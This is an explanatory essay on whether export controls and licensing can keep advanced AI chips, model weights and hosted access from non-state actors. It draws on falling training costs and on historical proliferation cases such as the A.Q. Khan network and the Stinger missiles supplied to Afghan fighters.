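# Can national borders contain access to advanced AI? How non-state actors obtain powerful technologies, and what export controls and licensing have done about it

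## What does it mean to contain a technology within borders?

An export control bars certain goods, software or knowledge from going to certain foreign destinations, users or uses without a government licence. States have long applied such controls to weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or other harmful ones. The United States has applied them to the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence since October 2022, and in June 2026 it applied them to named AI models.

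A government that restricts a technology wants to keep it from some people but not others, and many of the people it wants to exclude live where its inspectors and courts have little power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use items, may send officials abroad to vet a buyer before it grants a licence, or to check after delivery that the goods are where they should be. But under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, those officials have to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. A host government that does not want to help can delay a check or make it useless.

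How much this matters depends on what crosses the border. Training an AI model takes compute, the computing power supplied by large numbers of specialised chips. It produces model weights, a file of numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. A user abroad can therefore get advanced AI through goods (chips and the machines that make them), files, services (such as hosted access or rented compute), or knowledge (the papers, methods and people a team would need to build its own model).

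### How an export control works

Export law developed around goods, so a shipment of chips is the simplest example. A company that wants to sell AI chips to a buyer in another country has to establish whether US rules apply to them. The rules apply to everything inside the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent but 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. For some items, any controlled US content is enough. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security also claims authority over certain goods made wholly abroad, if they derive from specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment does. These rules are the most important ones for advanced chips, because most of the factories that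 make such chips are outside the United States.

The company then consults the control list, which describes items by technical specification. Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on where it is going. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country. The exporter must also ask who will finally hold the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes "catch-all" controls, which can cover unlisted items if they are destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

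If the sale does need a licence, officials judge the application under a stated policy, which may lean towards refusal or leave the outcome open. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarises a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved qualifying sales to China, including those of Nvidia's H200 chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include enough supply for US customers and testing by a third party in the United States. The seller must also provide information and assurances, most of which are promises about what people will do later in another country. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the seller must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military or weapons-related users, describe how the recipient screens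 its own customers, and list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

The obligations still apply after the chip is delivered. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may need its own licence. A chip that passes through a third country in transit counts as exported to its final destination. Even a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country is a regulated "in-country transfer". BIS broadened that idea considerably in its November 2026 rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre makes a transfer under the rule when it switches from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the chips stay in place. A controlled chip therefore almost always remains subject to US law, but US officials may not find out what has happened to it.

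### What a state can see and stop

Hardware gives a state the most opportunities for control. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and customs officers can inspect the shipments. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and fewer still can make the machines that produce them, so a government with influence over those companies holds a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that everyone downstream depends on. Large shipments also show up in trade figures. As BIS tightened controls on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Officials can use such figures to decide where to look, but not to identify who is using the chips. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of Brookings Institution essays by Kyle Chan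 and others, Michael O'Hanlon notes that a building full of computers is harder to recognise from outside than a nuclear plant, and concludes that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology.

Files are much harder to watch. Weights can cross a border in a network transfer that looks like any other, and the sender keeps the original. Brockmann writes that such intangible transfers are "much less visible" to the authorities, so enforcement has to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics, which can establish a violation after it has happened. Some companies and researchers who send the files may not realise they are exporters. A state does better to require the holder to have a licence or good security before anyone copies the file. BIS tried this in January 2025 with its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which also warned cloud companies that weights trained for certain foreign customers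 might leave the country "due to their digital nature". BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Once a developer publishes a file, the government generally loses both legal and practical control over it. BIS regulations don't cover unclassified software that anyone may obtain without restriction, for instance from a public website. A company could therefore need a licence to send a file to a single customer abroad, but not to release it to the whole world. This exemption is a policy choice, and BIS has narrowed it before. Files that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm remain controlled even when someone posts them on the open internet. The government may then have a case against the person who posted the file, but it can't recover the copies.

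For files that remain secret, the regulations already control the ability to read a file more than its location. Sending an unclassified file abroad under strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the key requires permission if the person doing so knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

Traditional export law fits services worst, because the customer receives neither the chip nor the weights. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore seemed able to rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The November 2026 rule required licences for large rentals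 of this kind. The June 2026 directive on models made by the US developer Anthropic rested on the claim that giving access to a model is itself an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this claim novel.

In practice, a model offered as a service is easier to control than a file of its weights. The provider has account records, can see how much each customer uses, and can cut a customer off immediately, which nobody can do to a person who already has the weights. But the state sees little of this directly. It relies on the provider, and the provider relies on what customers disclose about who they are. These controls also don't help against a foreign company that runs an open-weight model on hardware that US rules don't cover.

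People can carry knowledge across borders, so US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". If a laboratory in California reveals controlled technology to a foreign engineer on its staff, even in conversation or on a screen, that counts as an export to the engineer's country. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the usual applicants for licences include universities, research institutions and biochemical firms, while permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which the machine runs. A foreign employee may therefore be free to use a program but still need a licence to study how it works.

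Officials can check visas and staff lists, but they cannot listen to what colleagues tell each other. The law does not restrict most of these conversations. It exempts published information and "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unless the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. The rules do apply to results that a laboratory keeps to itself, but most general methods are still not controlled. Technology is controlled only if a controlled item "requires" it to reach the performance level that makes the item controlled. According to SIPRI's analysis, basic machine-learning algorithms usually have too many uses to meet that test.

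### Who is on the other side of the rule

A non-state actor is a person, group or company not acting as part of a government. Writers on security often use the term more narrowly. Chan, for example, is concerned with individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups". Qi Haotian, who replies to him in the same collection, objects that a simple division between state and non-state misses how the technology moves, since private companies, research communities and individual developers often stand between the government that regulates it and the people who use it. The wider sense is more useful for export controls, because non-state actors have three different roles.

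Some non-state actors want the technology for themselves, such as a criminal gang after better hacking tools or an armed movement after a weapon. Screening of end users catches such a group if it applies under its own name, but it has every reason not to. Others are private networks of brokers, front companies and smugglers that supply someone else and may have no use for the goods themselves. They sell the appearance of a lawful transaction, with a plausible buyer in a permitted country, and the rules on re-export and in-country transfer exist largely because of them. Their customer may well be a government. A network that moves chips to a state laboratory is a non-state actor working for a state, and we learn little from breaking it up about whether a terrorist cell could have got the same chips.

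The company that makes or runs the technology is seldom the adversary, but nearly everything passes through it, and the government relies on it to watch for violations. Much of US export law depends on whether the exporter had "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under the November 2026 rule, WilmerHale notes, exporters are presumed to have such knowledge if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information to verify compliance. The company can also undo a control by lawfully publishing its weights or by carelessly letting a thief copy them.

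### Stopping, delaying and raising the cost

People who argue over whether a control "works" often have different aims. They may want to stop the excluded party from getting the capability, to delay it, or to make the capability harder to get, so that the party must spend more money or effort or run a greater risk of arrest. Official statements mix these aims. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS undertakes to "prevent" certain foreign actors from exploiting advanced computing power based on US technology, and two sentences later to "undermine the ability" of companies to train advanced models with US chips. In its press release, BIS (2026) states a stricter aim, that the rule should ensure nobody can circumvent existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

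Each aim needs different evidence. A single smuggled shipment large enough for the purpose proves that a control did not stop access, but the control may still have been useful if it made the buyer pay double and wait a year. Showing delay requires an estimate of when the buyer would have succeeded without the control, which is always partly guesswork. The aims also overlap, because a cost that a large state pays without noticing may be more than a small group can raise, and for that group the control has stopped access. The effect of a leak depends on what leaks. A smuggler must take the same risk for each crate of chips, but one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it.

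Most US controls on AI target one state, China. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the November rule as a restriction on China's remote access to compute. The rule's central test is whether a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The data-centre restriction also applies only above a set amount of computing power. A criminal group based in an unlisted country that rented a modest amount of compute through an ordinary-looking firm would meet neither condition. The catch-all controls on weapons of mass destruction could still apply to the group, but an exporter who does not know what it intends has little reason to invoke them.

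How well controls work against a country is therefore poor evidence of how well they work against a non-state group. Controls might keep Chinese companies from training the largest models but do nothing to stop a gang from downloading a smaller one. Conversely, China could use its money, intelligence services and chip factories to get around a restriction that might stop a group with none of these.

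## Why might borders fail to hold AI?

The case against relying on borders has four premises:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so one leak is enough.
2. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.
3. A control binds one jurisdiction, while suppliers and users can move to another.
4. A dangerous user may already live inside the border.

If these premises are true, no government can use its border to keep a given AI ability from every dangerous non-state actor for long. Each premise describes a separate way for a control to fail, so refuting one of them does not show that border controls would work.

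### 1. One leak is enough

Copies of a model's weights can cross a border unseen, and Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that even the original is hard to track. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his paper asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, roughly what a portable hard drive holds. During training, developers also put many copies of the weights on different machines and save intermediate versions. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would therefore struggle to prove it. If the weights reached only a small group, the authorities might stop them spreading further, but they could hardly be sure they had found every copy.

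A thief also avoids most of the expense of developing a model. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The finished model can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs, so inspectors who watched every large data centre in the world could still miss a stolen model.

The file is useless without hardware, though, and chips can't be copied the way files can. Whoever holds the weights must still buy, rent or steal processors, and pay for more computing with each extra task. This is a small obstacle for someone who wants a few good answers, but a much larger one for a gang that wants thousands of copies of a model attacking computer networks around the clock.

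Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, argues in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that running costs are usually small compared with bad actors' budgets. He cites a paper in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. A critic replied under the post that models are still far from doing catastrophic tasks that cheaply. The critic thought the absolute cost does matter for the hardest tasks that people now pay models to do.

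According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of ability. The fall reflects several causes, including cheaper chips, companies' pricing decisions, and extra spending on training to make small models that are cheap to run. Scher quotes a stricter estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who measured the price of completing a whole benchmark and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At either rate, the cost of running a stolen model will only temporarily keep small groups from using it.

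### 2. A given ability keeps getting cheaper

A laboratory that keeps its model files secure can still lose its monopoly, because others can train their own models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner bases her argument on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

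Training the best model in the world costs more each year, so a government that cares about the frontier can concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But a government that cares about a fixed capability has more people to watch each year, because matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper. Toner puts AI-assisted terrorism in the fixed-capability group. A model that can help someone make smallpox can still do so after a better model comes out.

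She illustrates the effect on enforcement by imagining that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, enriched to a lower and lower level. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Later, they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is partly why controls on it have been workable.

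*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons for the falling cost of training AI. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. In the paper's example, training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

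#### How long until a small group can afford it?

Suppose a capability first costs C to train, and the cost falls by a factor r every year. After t years the cost is C divided by r to the power t. It reaches a budget B when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

Let C be $100 million, the upper figure Pilz et al. report for the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and let B be $1 million, which a well-funded criminal group might be able to raise. The answer then depends only on r, and researchers' estimates of r vary widely.

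The lowest of the four values used here comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not the refinements that developers now add afterwards.

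Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure by another method. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability additional compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore cut compute by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year and still reach the same capability. But the estimate of k rests on only twelve models. The three generations taken separately give yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full uncertainty range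 is 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, the compute required never falls and the formula gives no result.

Scher's method for MIRI was simpler. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out each model that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Over 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most. Scher calls this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Individual lines ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, and his critic thought so wide a spread showed the method to be unreliable. The critic also suspected that a few wastefully trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had made the trend look steeper than it was. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one other suspect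 model, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expects a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

All of these rates are in computing operations. Converting them to dollars requires adding the improvement in hardware. Pilz and colleagues estimate that operations per dollar double about every two years.

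| Yearly fall in compute (r) | Source of the rate | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the same estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. At that rate the wait in the example is two years, and the interval gives a range from just over one year to nearly seven. Its author, who had worked on some of the estimates, describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Planning around any single row of the table would be unwise, though most of the plausible rates give a wait of a few years or less.

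#### What the sum leaves out

The formula covers only a single training run. It leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which can rise even as training gets cheaper. When Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen, the newer one performed better and had taken about a tenth of the compute to train. But it was more expensive to use because it wrote far more text to reach each answer.

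The cost of computing time also leaves out data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gains, and notes that leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. A group with $1 million for computing time may still lack the data and the staff. Training a large model is difficult engineering, and much of the skill comes from practice and from working with people who have done it before.

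Some of the reduction in compute also depends on stronger models that already exist. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and his colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Scher included them, arguing that latecomers will in practice use whatever models already exist. His choice seems better for studying proliferation, but it means that the faster rates apply only to groups with access to someone else's stronger model.

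Small groups may also gain less from new methods than large companies do. The Epoch AI review describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If other improvements work the same way, rates of progress measured on big models will overstate what a small budget can do.

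But the calculation could also overstate how long the group would have to wait, because it assumes that the group starts from nothing. The group could instead download an open-weight model and adapt it. If a suitable model is available, the group does not have to wait for training costs to fall.

#### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance requires a smaller investment, so more people can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given investment buys higher performance, which helps those who invest the most. The paper's example has a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. The large developer gains a new ability first, then the company, and finally the individual, but by then the large developer has something better.

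The paper then relaxes its assumptions. Leading developers have in fact raised their spending faster than others and stopped publishing their best methods, and both widen the gap. Published or stolen weights close it for anyone who can run them. The gap also shrinks when there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while others caught up.

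This affects whether better models can protect people from weaker ones. A company with a large lead might find and repair software flaws before criminals with an older model can exploit them. According to the paper, this kind of defense is less likely to work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one had helped to design.

Pilz and his co-authors drew their 2023 curves as illustrations and did not fit them to data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, have since examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, greater compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as only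 a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score on a broad benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

Both effects therefore appear in the data, with some qualifications. Mertens and colleagues left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which most leading developers now build. They also relied on outside estimates of training compute for several proprietary models. They found that some companies are consistently more efficient than others, which suggests that part of the know-how stays inside firms and spreads more slowly than the headline rates imply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year, so the most advanced models are still moving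 further out of small groups' reach. This helps governments know who can build the most advanced systems, but it doesn't help them keep last year's abilities from criminals.

#### Is a delay worth having?

A government might accept that an ability will spread but still want to delay it. The formula gives a rough estimate of the possible delay. If the price of training falls by a factor of r each year, a control that doubles the price a group must pay delays the group by ln(2)/ln(r) years. That is about seven and a half months when r is 3, three and a half months when r is 10, and two months when r is 60. A control that raises the price tenfold delays the group by a full year when r is 10. The faster the price of training falls, the less delay a given control causes, though a few months could still matter a great deal to a hospital that has to replace its software.

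Several people who doubt containment accept this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think restrictions can delay access by a few months at most, but agree that early access to new models could give defenders time to prepare. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. She objects to the idea that a government could deny access indefinitely.

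### 3. Suppliers and users can move

US officials need help from other governments to enforce their controls abroad, and Barnett describes several ways around them. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, so the usual financial and supply-chain checks can't trace them. A state that refuses to co-operate can build up its own hardware, and researchers can move to a country where nobody monitors their work. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the main techniques for building AI systems are well known. A user who cannot get a controlled American model may be able to download a foreign one that is only months behind it.

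Barnett concludes that restraint would have to be international. Under the scheme he discusses, states would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival states verify that they had done so. This requires much more of governments than an export control does, and he admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept it today.

Chipmaking is the main exception to this mobility. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but Barnett regards the small number of chipmakers and suppliers as an advantage for governments. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a chipmaker that dislikes its government's rules cannot easily reopen elsewhere. This bottleneck matters more given the findings of Mertens and his co-authors, because a company or country without growing access to compute will probably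 fall behind at the frontier.

The bottleneck works best against buyers who need very many chips. Toner calls semiconductor controls "useless" against someone with eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Barnett expects tracking new chips from the factory to be far easier than finding those already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly, and a non-state group may need only a small share of a very large total.

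Large buyers may also evade controls through distributed training, in which developers split one training run among many separate clusters, each of which might be too small to attract attention. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. If the technique becomes good enough, controls on large clusters will be less effective because scattered chips will be more useful to people who want to train their own models.

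### 4. The user may already be inside

An export control applies only when something counts as an export. A U.S. citizen who uses an American company's model at home to plan an attack has exported nothing, and the deemed-export rule does not cover citizens. Stopping every chip and file at the border would not affect this person's access.

After Americans carried out the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill on bomb-making instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime. The first draft would have restricted far more people than the few who meant harm, and broad limits on AI models have the same problem.

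To keep an ability from a dangerous resident, a government has to restrict what everyone in the country can use. Kapoor and Narayanan think serious enforcement would mean licensing model releases, restricting open weights and even limiting hosted access. The burden would fall on companies and ordinary users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It would also grow as the ability became cheaper, as in Toner's imaginary world, where inspectors end up examining people's gardens.

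A state is far more powerful at home than abroad. It can require companies that offer hosted access to check their customers, and it can demand records, search buildings and make arrests. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should verify their customers' identities and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. They also recommend controls on physical supplies an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. These measures apply to citizens and foreigners alike, and the controls on supplies remain useful after a model has leaked. The measures are much weaker against a resident who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because the authorities may have no sign of that person until they order materials, break into a network or tell somebody about the plan.

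## How have non-state groups obtained weapons and military technology?

Governments were trying to keep weapons from private groups long before they tried to control AI. The groups that got them anyway mostly used one of four routes: private smuggling networks, gifts from friendly states, ordinary commercial purchases, or leaks from governments. Border controls were more likely to work against some of these routes than others.

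### A private supply network: A.Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the 1970s for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, after further enrichment, a bomb. Khan went home to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, and according to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, he based his first centrifuge on a URENCO design. Many Western countries opposed the programme, so he bought parts discreetly through mostly European middlemen. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he and his associates later used the same contacts to sell. They wanted money, and Khan also resented Western controls on nuclear technology.

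Iran was the first major customer, in 1987. Much of what investigators know about the later deals comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled the network's money. In the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), Tahir says he sent two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash for them, carried in two briefcases. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. Khan also approached Iraqi officials in 1990, but they suspected a sting and asked for a sample. They later told United Nations inspectors that they had received nothing.

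Libya placed by far the largest order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, gives the history in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008). Libyan officials turned Khan down in 1984 because they thought enrichment was beyond their country's means. They came back to him a few years later, and after 2000 they ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and all the supporting equipment. The network also gave them documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

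#### Splitting the order

Each of these centrifuges had about a hundred different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts. No single supplier could have made them all without attracting attention. Albright and Hinderstein explain that the network matched each type of part to a workshop that could make it. A factory in Malaysia made fixed aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of the total. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from European components, and a South African company built equipment for handling the uranium gas. The workshops sent their products with false end-user certificates to Dubai, where they were repackaged for Libya. The IAEA eventually listed 13 countries where the network had used suppliers or manufacturers.

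The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), shows how little each participant needed to know. It had about 30 permanent staff and normally made parts for vehicles and other machines. Tahir offered it a one-off contract, worth about 13 million ringgit, to make parts supposedly for the oil and gas industry. The aluminium came from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore and was not on any control list. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant sent by Tahir, took back each drawing when a part was finished and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk.

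Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent four consignments to Dubai. Malaysia's nuclear licensing officials later looked at photographs of the parts and said they might belong to "many possible mechanical device or devices". An ordinary customs officer would probably not have identified them either. The police concluded that the factory's managers had not known what they were making. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the police relied heavily on Tahir's account and the Malaysian prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware.

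The network looked for countries with capable factories and weak export laws. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* names Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa. The network also took advantage of the trust given to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, who agree to common rules on nuclear exports. South Africa and Turkey were members, so companies there could buy sensitive items from other members with almost no checks on what they would do with them.

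#### Exposure

Informants exposed the network. US intelligence had partly penetrated it by 2000, and by 2003 Western agencies had sources inside it. On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. According to one account in *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), Daniel Salisbury's commentary for the London think tank RUSI, US and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. The containers held thousands of parts from SCOPE's fourth consignment. The earlier three had left Malaysia without trouble.

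Even with such good information, the searchers missed another container of advanced centrifuge parts on the same ship, according to IAEA officials cited by the Arms Control Association. Tahir claimed he sent Libya more electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later. The seizure mattered mostly because it showed the Libyan government how much the United States and Britain knew. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television early in 2004, and Pakistan's government gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest.

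Libya had received poor value for its money. According to the former CIA director George Tenet, whom Salisbury quotes, the agency believed that Khan had charged $100 million, but the Libyans thought the price was $200 million. Libya never received the rotating parts for the advanced centrifuges and never put uranium into any of its machines. Controls were partly responsible, as the Los Angeles Times (2008) reports that equipment from an earlier deal sat in a Dubai warehouse after the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992. But Libya still obtained 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more by 1997. A shortage of engineers and industry also held the programme back. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

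Khan's network was only partly private. Its best goods came from a state programme, and successive Pakistani governments denied the trade and obstructed investigations. Khan said he had acted alone, but many experts doubt this. His known customers were all governments, though suspicions remain that some of his associates helped al-Qaeda obtain nuclear secrets.

The Khan network's designs were harder to contain than its members. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was electronic and so easy to copy. Albright and Hinderstein feared that these files could become the core of another network. Twenty years later, Salisbury knew of no later network quite like Khan's. Iran had meanwhile set up its own buying operation, which an expert quoted in Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* thought was at least as large as Khan's.

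### Supply by a state: Stingers and the Houthis

In 1986 the United States began supplying Stingers, which are shoulder-fired guided anti-aircraft missiles, to the Afghan mujahideen, who were fighting the Soviet army and the Afghan government it supported. The missiles reached them through Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) puts the number at roughly 1,000, at a total cost of at least $30 million, while the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, says several hundred.

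Afghan fighters may have fired as many as 250 Stinger missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation* gives one estimate that they damaged or destroyed hundreds of aircraft. Many American officials credited the missile with forcing the Soviet army to leave Afghanistan in 1989. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) says this is still disputed.

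US officials knew the risk while they were still delivering missiles to Afghan rebels. In the Los Angeles Times' *Terror Use of Afghan Rebel Missiles Feared* (1988), senior officials speak of "serious concern" that Iranian or other terrorists would get the missiles after the war. They continued the deliveries because defeating the Soviet army was their priority.

#### Trying to buy them back

The CIA first hoped to trade humanitarian and reconstruction supplies for the unused Stinger missiles, but the Afghan commanders refused. Many of them saw a Stinger as a status symbol as well as something to sell. The agency then offered cash. It received $10 million for this under President George H.W. Bush and asked for another $55 million in July 1993. By then, a missile that had cost $25,000 to $30,000 sold for over $100,000 on the black market.

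The CIA's offers were part of the reason. According to Slate, it paid at least $100,000 a missile and perhaps as much as $200,000, which pushed up the market price. Sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and have cash left over. At those prices, the $65 million would have bought between 325 and 650 Stingers, even if all of it had been spent on missiles. The Small Arms Survey says the programme recovered only a few dozen. US forces resumed the search after the attacks of September 2001, and one unnamed source told Dawn that more than 200 were still missing and that the going rate was $120,000. Iran probably obtained some of the missiles, by buying them or by confiscating them from Afghans who had strayed over the border.

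Gifts of this kind were common. SIPRI concluded in 2007, from patchy data, that governments had been "a major, if not the largest" source of portable anti-aircraft missiles for terrorists and insurgents. In one case SIPRI mentions, the CIA reportedly bought Soviet missiles from a corrupt Polish general for the Afghans. In 2003 the main arms-exporting states agreed to discourage transfers to anyone but another state.

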